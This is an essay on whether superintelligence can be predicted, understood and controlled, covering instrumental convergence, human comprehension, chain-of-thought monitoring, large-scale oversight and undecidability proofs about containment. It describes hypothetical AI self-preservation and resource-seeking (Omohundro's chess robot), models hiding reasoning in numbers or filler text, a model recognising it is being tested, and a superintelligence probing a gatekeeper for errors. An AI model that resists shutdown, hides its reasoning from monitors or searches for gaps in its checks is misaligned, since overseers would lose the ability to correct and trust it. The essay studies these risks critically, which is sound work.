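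Bostrom's reliance on design follows from his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths, and that anyone who truly grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it. If they were right, people could expect any superintelligence to act morally, which would be a fourth ground for prediction. Bostrom replied that a mind might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts.

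In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung also rejects the objection and gives tentative reasons to think that the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence trained by methods like today's. But he leaves open how hard it is to give such a system harmless goals. The thesis concerns which goals are possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating it as a claim about which goals are likely, since developers don't choose goals at random.

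### Means that serve almost any goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed the argument from convergent means before Bostrom gave it that name. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described several "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to resist being turned off, because it would then play no more games. It has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone changed the goal to draughts. It also has a reason to improve itself, because faster algorithms would improve its play from then on. More computers and energy would help too, and its goal gives it no reason to consider who owns them. Omohundro concluded that a careless design would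 behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even without a survival instinct or ill will.

Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading. Most people file tax returns because failing to do so would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody has an urge to fill in the forms. His own version is also more cautious, with exceptions for each of the means:

- A program that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goal survives.
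- Better thinking isn't always worth its cost. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain.
- An agent that can't gather resources cheaply, or has no good way to use them, may do better to spend its time on something else.

Even an agent with a modest goal might keep using more resources. Bostrom considered one that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then check again. Suppose it starts with a 1 percent chance of having made a mistake, and each check halves this. After ten checks the chance is about 0.001 percent, and another check would only halve that. But the gain never reaches zero, so if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action serves its goal better, it never stops. If its designers add even a small penalty for using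 resources, it stops at some point. The forecast of endless expansion therefore depends on details of the goal, although the argument was supposed to hold regardless of them.

Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent the unwanted means just by forbidding them. If they blocked a system from changing its own code, for example, it might build another program to make the improvement. This is a good objection to relying on rules when a system is already very capable and has a reason to get round them. It is a weaker objection to shaping the goal itself, which his definition of a drive allows for.

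Even if all the convergent means are real, they let us predict rather little. Bostrom pointed out that people could foresee that a superintelligence would pursue these means but not which specific actions it would take, a case of Vingean uncertainty. John Danaher, who explained the thesis for the IEET, a technology think tank, concluded that it makes superintelligent AI "slightly more predictable".

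### How much convergence is left after the criticism

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the argument with decision theory. He imagined an agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and asked whether rationality alone would make some of her choices more likely than others. His draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, concluded that people should give no better than even odds that Sia's choices will promote her survival, her intelligence, new technology or her resources.

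If Sia's desires are random, they are as likely to favour a world in which she is poor as one in which she is rich. Most people assume she would be better off rich because they imagine she wants the sort of things money buys.

The final version of Gallow's paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, does find some biases. Sia is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, that preserve her desires, and that give her more choices later. As an example of the last bias, suppose Sia can press a red button that leads to a single outcome, or a green one that lets her choose among nine others. If her preferences among the ten outcomes are random, her favourite is among the green button's nine outcomes nine times out of ten.

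This restores part of the original argument. Shutdown usually ends an agent's choices, and resources usually add to them, so an agent with random desires would often avoid shutdown and gather resources for this reason alone. Gallow's conclusion about resources may therefore reflect what his models leave out, since they include few choices like seizing a power station and deciding later how to use it. But an agent's preferred outcome can happen without the agent. If Sia wanted a cure for a disease and expected a better system to replace her, shutdown might suit her.

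Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubted that it predicts much. Often nobody can say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A large fortune, for example, is better for some purposes and control of a small country for others. This matters less when absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can have everything doesn't have to choose between kinds of power. So the prediction that an AI will seek power is strongest for a superintelligence that could take over, and weak for the many systems that couldn't.

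Convergent means are a reason for concern, but they aren't enough to predict disaster. Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome also depends on three conditions they don't establish: the system has goals that leave out human interests, it has enough power to override people, and it has no better way to achieve its goals than overriding them.

### Competition and physical law

If there are many superintelligences, the track hypothesis fails, but competition makes other predictions possible. Omohundro argued that competition pushes agents towards rational behaviour. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a city they prefer. After three moves they are back where they started and $30 poorer. Rivals have a reason to find and exploit such flaws, and Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove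 its own before they did.

The prediction that a superintelligence would be rational is weaker than it seems. Bostrom noted that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit it. Behaviour that looks inconsistent can also be rational, since a person who keeps circling between three cities may like travelling. An observer who knows that a system is perfectly rational but doesn't know its goals can predict very little of its behaviour, even if they can explain almost any of it afterwards.

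Knowing that agents compete helps more in predicting which of them will become important than in predicting how each will reason. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources. One reinvests enough to grow by 10 percent a year, and the other grows by 5 percent because it spends more on its other aims. After a century, the first group is about 105 times as large. So if nothing restrains growth, the systems that expand fastest will end up with most of the resources, whatever the original mix of aims. But laws and agreements often restrain growth, and superintelligences might be better than people at making lasting agreements.

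In the email discussion, Hanson used economics to forecast the pace of growth without assuming anything about the goals of AI systems. He estimated that if computers came to dominate the economy and total computing power kept growing at the same rate it was growing then, the economy might double about every two years. At the growth rates of recent decades, doubling takes more than twenty years.

Physical law limits what can happen whether there is one superintelligence or many. Vinge suggested that after a singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. Nielsen gave counterexamples, and Vinge accepted that some were good. If relativity is right, a faster-than-light signal could carry a message into the past, which physicists have strong reasons to think is impossible. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.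 They derived this from principles known since the 1920s, so people may discover further limits on a superintelligence without any new physics.

Nielsen also cited a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which asks for the output of an enormous logic circuit, given a much shorter description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen thought this had also been proved for quantum computers, but it is still only widely believed.

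The limit on energy use matters more to people. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled every two years, as the economy does in Hanson's estimate, it would match the absorbed sunlight after 25 years. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, so the Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Its absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19, which means an average of almost 70°C instead of 15°C.

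Long before then, either energy use on Earth would stop growing, most of the growth would move into space, or the planet would become uninhabitable for humans. Economies can grow faster than their energy use, which would delay the problem. The calculation holds for any superintelligence, but it doesn't show which of the three would happen.

### Knowing the broad features without knowing who survives

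People could be fairly confident about the broad features of a world after superintelligence and still not know whether humans will live in it. A sphere of machines spreading through space might look much the same from another galaxy whether humans had sent it or had long been extinct. The broad features follow from what most goals have in common, but most possible goals don't require humans to exist. Predicting human survival therefore requires knowing a superintelligence's particular goals, or how people could restrain it.

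Disagreements among experts show this too. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect people to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose all power. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will develop and how capable it will become, but disagree about whether its operators can control it, and therefore about what would happen to the people alive at the time. A third camp rejects their shared forecast and expects AI to replace much human work without overturning civilisation.

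Here are five statements about a world after superintelligence, with what would justify believing each one.

| Statement | What would justify it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends signals faster than light | Well-tested physics | A basic error in relativity |
| A single dominant superintelligence gathers far more energy and matter than humanity uses today | Evidence that its goal keeps benefiting from more resources and that it can get them cheaply | A goal with a built-in limit, or a cost on using resources |
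| Competing AI-run companies sell easily copied goods at close to cost | Many sellers, enforceable contracts and no collusion | A monopoly, a cartel or state control |
| Humans still exist a century later | Good evidence about the systems' goals, or about restraints that work | Mistaken goals, or a war between systems |
| Humans can still overrule the AI systems | Evidence that the systems accept correction and that people keep the means to correct them | A takeover, or a gradual surrender of power |

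The statement about energy and matter describes what happens if one system dominates, so a forecaster could be 90 percent sure of it and still doubt that it will ever apply. Suppose she gives a 40 percent chance that one system comes to dominate, a 70 percent chance that its goal would then be open-ended, and a 90 percent chance that such a system would gather the resources. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25 percent. Readers can easily mistake a confident conditional forecast for a confident forecast about the future. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

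Predictions about whether humans would survive and whether they would have power also need separate evidence. Elephants survive in reserves because people value them, but the elephants have no say in where the fences go. A superintelligence that cared about people might likewise keep them safe and comfortable without letting them change its plans. Its builders could succeed in making it care about human welfare and still leave people with no way to correct it.

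People might also give up power without any conflict. Amadori and colleagues' account of the extinction doctrine includes scenarios where AI systems gradually replace humans in the economy, politics and the rest of society. Each replacement might look sensible at the time, since a company that kept slower human managers would lose business to one that replaced them. Predicting whether humans stay in charge would therefore require predicting what power people will choose to hand over, as well as what the AI systems will do with it.

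## Whether humans could understand a superintelligence

People who understood a superintelligence could better decide how much power to give it. Understanding can be easier than prediction. A chess student who could never have predicted a grandmaster's move may still follow it once the grandmaster explains it. Vinge's argument about prediction therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible. He argued for that claim with a separate comparison.

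### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge imagined bringing Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes Vinge's view that someone could explain to Twain in a day or two how the world worked, while a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge expected superintelligence to leave people in the goldfish's position, unlike past technical progress, which they could understand once it was explained.

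In a day or two, someone could tell Twain what a mobile phone does, but not how its chips work. Most people in 1997 couldn't have explained that either. Vinge's standard for understanding was therefore low, and he made a strong claim in saying that humans wouldn't get even the rough picture that Twain would.

Vinge later softened the claim. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he still held that things smarter than humans would be beyond human understanding, but added that this might be a moot point if people became smarter along the way. He recalled meeting the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the change would seem smooth to anyone who took part in it, as he told Vinge he intended to do.

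The comparison works only if humans would fail to understand a superintelligence for the same reason that goldfish fail to understand humans.

### Language as a threshold

In the 1998 debate, Hanson doubted that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each one a mystery to those well below it. He thought goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Human ancestors at some point acquired a general language, and theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems of this kind and much more restricted ones. People who have language can learn about things they would never have discovered, as many teenagers do when they learn calculus.

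Hanson accepted that the best account of new kinds of mind might need concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop these concepts or have them explained. He gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after a few years of serious work.

This is a good reply to the goldfish comparison as Vinge stated it, but there could be a second threshold above language. Humans might be as unaware of what they are missing as a goldfish is, so their failure to imagine such a threshold is poor evidence against it. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The article adds that natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to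 understand black holes. That is a reason not to assume that human understanding is unlimited, but it doesn't establish a limit, since humans came to understand quantum theory without being designed for that either.

### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argues that there can be no second threshold. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

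1. All thinking is computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other computer, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. Therefore humans can think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can remove those limits.

The second premise is a standard result in computer science, and it is why an old laptop can in principle run any program that a data centre can. Another participant in the 1998 debate similarly thought that a superior mind would differ from a human one as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

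Deutsch answered Rees in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He considered aliens with a special part of the brain that lets them grasp something beyond quantum mechanics. According to Patel's transcript, *David Deutsch*, he said this part could only be another computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person with one could have the same thoughts.

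A person who can emulate a thought may not understand it. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's search by hand would get the same move as the program, but might have no idea why the move was good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the questions or his answers. Some philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they do, the man himself doesn't know what he is saying.

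Deutsch also expects real understanding because, following Popper, he holds that every thinker creates explanations in the same basic way, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. If that is right, a superintelligence's explanations would be of a kind that humans already create. But many philosophers dispute this theory of knowledge, whereas the result about universal computers is a theorem.

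Patel objected to the last step of the argument, doubting that people could easily expand their brains' memory and speed as far as they liked. No existing implant makes a healthy person think faster. Surgeons would need years to test one that did, so in an intelligence explosion people might fall far behind before they had a way to catch up.

Patel also asked whether adults who struggle to read the expiry date on a driving licence could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that most of them could if they acquired the necessary ideas and culture, though they might never want to badly enough. He even guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. This is a very generous sense of "could", because apes as they are would still be unable to understand quantum theory, even if an altered one might. Deutsch would presumably reply that humans,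 unlike apes, already have the right kind of program and need only more speed and memory. If so, humans are not like goldfish, but whether any actual person would understand a superintelligence still depends on how much time and memory that takes.

### Explanations that are too long

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* argues that quantitative limits on human minds amount to qualitative ones. A truly universal computer has infinite memory and can run any program, but people have finite memories and can't wipe and reload their brains, so some theories may be too large for anyone to hold in mind.

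Reading time alone limits how much a human could understand. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week gets through about 31 million words a year. An explanation of 31 billion words would take her a thousand years to read, so it would be no use to her even if she could understand every sentence.

Mathematics already has a proof that no person could read in full. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that you can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes. At six characters to a word, a full-time reader would need about a million years to finish it. Every step is elementary, but nobody has a short explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825.

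A shorter explanation may exist, since mathematicians often replace a long proof with a shorter one. But they can't count on this, because logicians have shown that some short theorems have only extremely long proofs.

Hanson replied that individuals have limits on the complexity they can handle, but humanity as a whole does not. Groups already manage systems that no single member understands. A thousand people could divide the thousand-year explanation between them and finish in a year.

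Dividing the explanation of a superintelligence among many readers would work well if it fell into separate parts. The design of an aircraft does to some extent, so the engine specialists don't need to know much about the seats. But the readers could easily miss an important point that depended on how the parts interact. A thousand readers form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might hold two facts that are harmless separately and dangerous together. The readers would also have to finish before the system they were reading about was replaced.

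The LessWrong comment points out that AI systems are finite too. A superintelligence might therefore build its successors from simple, separate parts for its own convenience, which would also make them easier for people to follow. But a part that is simple for a superintelligence might still be too large for a person to understand.

### Grasping, checking and trusting

People often accept results they don't understand, sometimes with good reason. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers. A person who knows some algebra might instead notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and so understand why the claim is true. Someone else might believe a calculator because it has always been right before.

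Only someone who understands the explanation can easily apply it to other cases. She can see that 3,599 is 60² − 1², and therefore 59 times 61, while someone who just checked the original answer by multiplying has learned nothing about 3,599. Checking gives just as much certainty about the original claim, but it requires a test that is easier than finding the answer. Multiplication is such a test here, but there is no comparable test for the claim that a new economic policy is the best available.

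A system's record of success can justify trusting it without an explanation or a test, but only if new cases resemble the old ones. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record against human players until some of them began to build the kind of position it handled badly.

People might be able to check some of a superintelligence's results even if nobody understood its reasons. How well they can do either with today's systems is partly an empirical question.

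### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that humans didn't have, and tested whether experts could learn them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became much stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in its neural network, although the program was never trained on human games.

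They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v. The score v · z, where z is the network's internal activity in a given position, measures how strongly the concept is present. To find v, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and one that it considered worse. They required the score to be higher at every step of the preferred line, or lower at every step if the plan was meant to avoid something. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, so that most entries would be zero and irrelevant detail would drop out.

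They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed examples of it to another AI system and checked whether that system improved faster at similar positions. To test whether it was new, they compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. In the late layers they chose to search, AlphaZero's games produced patterns that could not be built from those in the human games, and a concept counted as new if it relied on these extra patterns.

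In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero pulls the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name the concept behind this plan without oversimplifying it.

The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. They tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and then tried new puzzles. Schut and colleagues reported that all four improved, and the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

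This is evidence for Hanson's view, since the players learned from examples alone. But Schut and colleagues called the study preliminary, and with only four players it is hard to tell whether they learned a concept or got used to a type of puzzle. They were also among the best in the world, so the result is weak evidence about what other people could learn.

The experiment in the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) shows that some superhuman knowledge is teachable, but not how much. The preprint's conclusion that AlphaZero's additional knowledge was ultimately not beyond human grasp is too broad, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts they couldn't teach to another program, and their method could miss any concept that doesn't correspond to a single list of numbers. Chess is also a favourable case, because an expert can take in a whole position at a glance.

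### Hundreds of proofs at once

In mathematics, people have recently begun to check results faster than they can understand them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, and each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing on average.

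Humans check results much more slowly than an AI system could produce them. At three hours each, a single system could produce 372 results in under seven weeks, not counting the problems it failed to solve. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each result, one person would need over fourteen years for all of them.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claimed results. One is an answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. Another is a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. When the article appeared, mathematicians had not confirmed these results, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased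 model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power but did not publish the prompts.

Early expert reactions were mixed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who saw that one of his favourite problems was among those solved and tried to read the paper. He found it so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

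A confident proof from an AI system isn't enough to show that a result is true. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that, in the mathematicians' own tests, AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten, but experts accepted only two. OpenAI then tried the problems with a newer model and judged six of its proofs likely to be correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those six.

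OpenAI therefore also published versions of many of the October proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel can accept a proof without being able to follow it. Techno-Science reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version.

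But Lean can't check whether a proof is about the right statement. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The kernel will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which most readers would call false. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. In research mathematics, such a mistake can be hidden several layers deep in the definitions, so an expert still has to read and understand them. Techno-Science also notes that a Lean proof doesn't establish whether a result is new or important.

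Mathematicians may come to understand many of these proofs over the next few years. Bad writing can make even a shallow paper unintelligible, and OpenAI has said that it will improve the presentation and fund workshops on the major results. For now, mathematicians can have good evidence that a theorem is true without knowing why.

This kind of checking requires an exact statement of the claim being checked. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, but there is no agreed formal statement of "this system will not harm people". Proposals to control self-improving AI with a fixed checker face the same difficulty.

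### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to cheat on a test, a person or another program can notice. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites a joint paper by researchers from most of the major AI companies, who considered the chain of thought a real opportunity for safety.

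But the text is an incomplete record of how the model reaches its answer. Lermen cites evidence that models don't always reason in it, and that it becomes less faithful as they get larger and more capable. One group of researchers trained models to reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Another showed that a model can use meaningless filler text to carry out hidden steps of a calculation. OpenAI has said that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing, fell with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026.

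Researchers can also look inside the network, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. In 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's tests of its Mythos model, tools that search for particular patterns of internal activity found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. The model mentioned this in only about 1 percent. Some of the 29 percent may be false alarms, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people who read only the text would miss most cases. The results also suggest that researchers may be able to find some of what the text leaves out, at least when they know which pattern to look for.

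AI systems that design their own successors could make a superintelligence harder to understand. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that future systems may communicate mainly with one another, in code or languages suited to machines. This could happen even if they didn't want secrecy, because reasoning in words may be slower than reasoning in numbers, and Lermen points out that an automated researcher that aims only at efficiency might adopt the faster method. People could forbid this, but their systems would then be slower or less capable.

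### Overseeing research through summaries

Even perfectly readable reasoning would be of limited use if there were too much of it to read. Lermen considers 10,000 AI researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which adds up to almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. In about an hour, the AI researchers could write an explanation that would take one person a thousand years to read.

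These numbers may be too high, since agents often wait for experiments and may run more slowly than assumed. But a tenth as many agents at a tenth of the speed would still write about a hundred times as much as the thousand people could read.

Overseers would therefore have to rely on summaries. To reduce the output by a factor of ten thousand, an AI system would have to summarize a 100,000-word book in ten words. Lermen projects that if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, the factor will reach a million by 2030, or one word for every ten such books. Each overseer would see at most a thousandth of these summaries.

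Some companies already depend on AI to monitor AI. At Anthropic, people see only a tiny share of the transcripts that the company's review system flags. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta and a co-author of the September paper on automated AI research, told the Wall Street Journal that AI is now needed to monitor AI agents because human abilities alone are not enough (reported in 정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*).

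The volume of text makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Most of what AI researchers write will be routine, and the director of a large laboratory doesn't read every email and notebook either. But she can usually assume that her staff would notice and report anything alarming. An AI system that writes the summaries has to decide what counts as alarming, and people would need a reason to trust its decisions. Lermen observes that building a reliable overseer is one of the unsolved problems of AI safety, so people can't assume they will have one.

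People also tend to stop checking a system that has been right many times, as psychologists have found with other kinds of automation. Lermen expects this tendency to be worse in research, where errors are hard to spot.

Random checks would help. If one transcript in a thousand contains a serious problem, people who read 3,000 at random have a 95 percent chance of reading at least one of them. If the problem occurs once in a billion transcripts, they would have to read about three billion for the same chance. They would also have to recognise the problem, which for advanced research could require understanding much of the work around it.

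## The argument that a superintelligence cannot be controlled in principle

Overseers who can't follow most of what an AI system does might still control it, for example by confining it or by giving it the right aims before switching it on. Several writers argue that every such attempt would fail against a superintelligence, however much care and money people put into it. This is a much stronger claim than saying that people aren't ready yet, because it has to cover methods nobody has invented.

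The arguments apply to different kinds of control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists methods that cover most of them. "Boxing" a system, which means limiting what it can sense and do, is containment. A tripwire that shuts the system down when it becomes dangerous is correction. Programming ethical rules into it, or teaching it to stay within limits, sets its aims beforehand. Running it on poor hardware limits its ability, and perhaps how fast it improves.

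Controlling a system is also different from controlling what happens. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing about loss of control never defines what people would lose. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control of their food supply if AI systems disrupted deliveries badly enough, even if no AI had gained control of anything. People could also keep control of their food supply without being able to direct every AI system. So a proof that nobody can control a particular system wouldn't settle whether people could still reliably achieve their goals.

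### A proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known mathematical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagined a procedure that examines any program and its input, and lets the program run if and only if it wouldn't harm humans. They proved that no such procedure can be right about every program.

The proof relies on a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, which will happen. If one existed, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction.

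The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm always works out, in a finite time, whether a program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step hurts nobody, and then carries out some harmful act.
4. The new program reaches the harmful act only if T stops. It therefore harms humans if T stops, and doesn't if T runs forever.
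5. Apply Harm to the new program. Its answer also settles whether T stops.
6. Harm would therefore solve Turing's problem for every program, which is impossible. So there is no such procedure as Harm.

For example, suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. A gatekeeper that could determine whether the combined program was dangerous would also settle whether such a number exists.

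Whether a program will harm humans is therefore undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether it will do harm would then be as hard as predicting every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues also draw on a more general theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If the answer to a yes-or-no question about what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints the letter X, is yes for some programs and no for others, then no procedure can answer it correctly for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the restriction to what programs do when they state the theorem.

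They infer from it that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived. That is true only in the sense that no test for superintelligence would work on every possible program. A test can still work on a particular program, as when people learned that Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion by having it play him.

### What the proof leaves possible

The gatekeeper in the proof must never wrongly allow or block a program. A weaker one could answer "can't tell" for some programs and block those too. The Linux operating system has a gatekeeper of this kind, which checks small programs before users can load them into the system's core. Until 2019 it rejected any program that contained a loop, because a loop might never end, although most do.

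A gatekeeper like this can in principle stop every harmful program, but it also stops many harmless ones. That would satisfy many people who are worried about safety, though not Alfonseca and colleagues, who call a machine containable only if the control strategy lets it act whenever there is no reason to predict harm. But if a gatekeeper blocked nearly everything a superintelligence proposed, there would be little reason to build the superintelligence. Real gatekeepers can also contain errors, and security researchers have found ways to get harmful programs past the one in Linux.

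*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a related objection. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. In the same way, engineers can prove facts about a particular program, especially if they write it with the proof in mind. They have done so for an operating system.

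Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They accepted that such proofs work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be restricted that way. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

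CSER is right about the logic but somewhat optimistic about the practice. AI agents already write and run code that nobody has seen before, and recursive self-improvement would consist largely of doing this. Designers could require a proof of safety for each new program, but they would then have to give up every program that nobody could prove safe, which might include the most useful ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of containment with the busy beaver problem, which has since become evidence for both sides. Among simple programs of a given size, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most marks on a tape before it stops. No procedure can identify it for every size. When they wrote, nobody had identified it for programs with five internal states, and about forty of these programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group that included many amateurs settled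 the five-state case by proving that, of the nearly 17 trillion such programs, none that stops runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. So people solved every case of one size, although the general problem is undecidable. But a six-state program found in 2010 writes more than 10^18,267 marks before it stops, and mathematicians may never settle all the other six-state programs.

Another reply is that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. This is true but of little practical use, because even a computer with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits, and nobody could check them all.

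The 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had the same proof but fewer qualifications. The 2021 version adds that approximate methods might make the gatekeeper's error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem.

However, a superintelligence could still get past a gatekeeper with a tiny error rate. Suppose the gatekeeper wrongly passes one harmful program in a million. A superintelligence that had its own copy of the gatekeeper and could test ten million harmful programs on it would almost certainly find one that passed. Because error rates describe typical cases, they don't show how well the gatekeeper would hold up against a clever opponent that looks for unusual cases where it fails, as the program that beat KataGo did.

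### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can check every AI system and propose building only systems that people can check. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input and then stops, so in principle somebody could test it on every possible input. In practice nobody could do this, because a 300-bit input, about 38 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

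They therefore recommend a filter. Let J(i, o) be a program that checks whether output o is an acceptable response to input i. The system releases the model's output if J accepts it, and otherwise releases a dummy output that J is known to accept.

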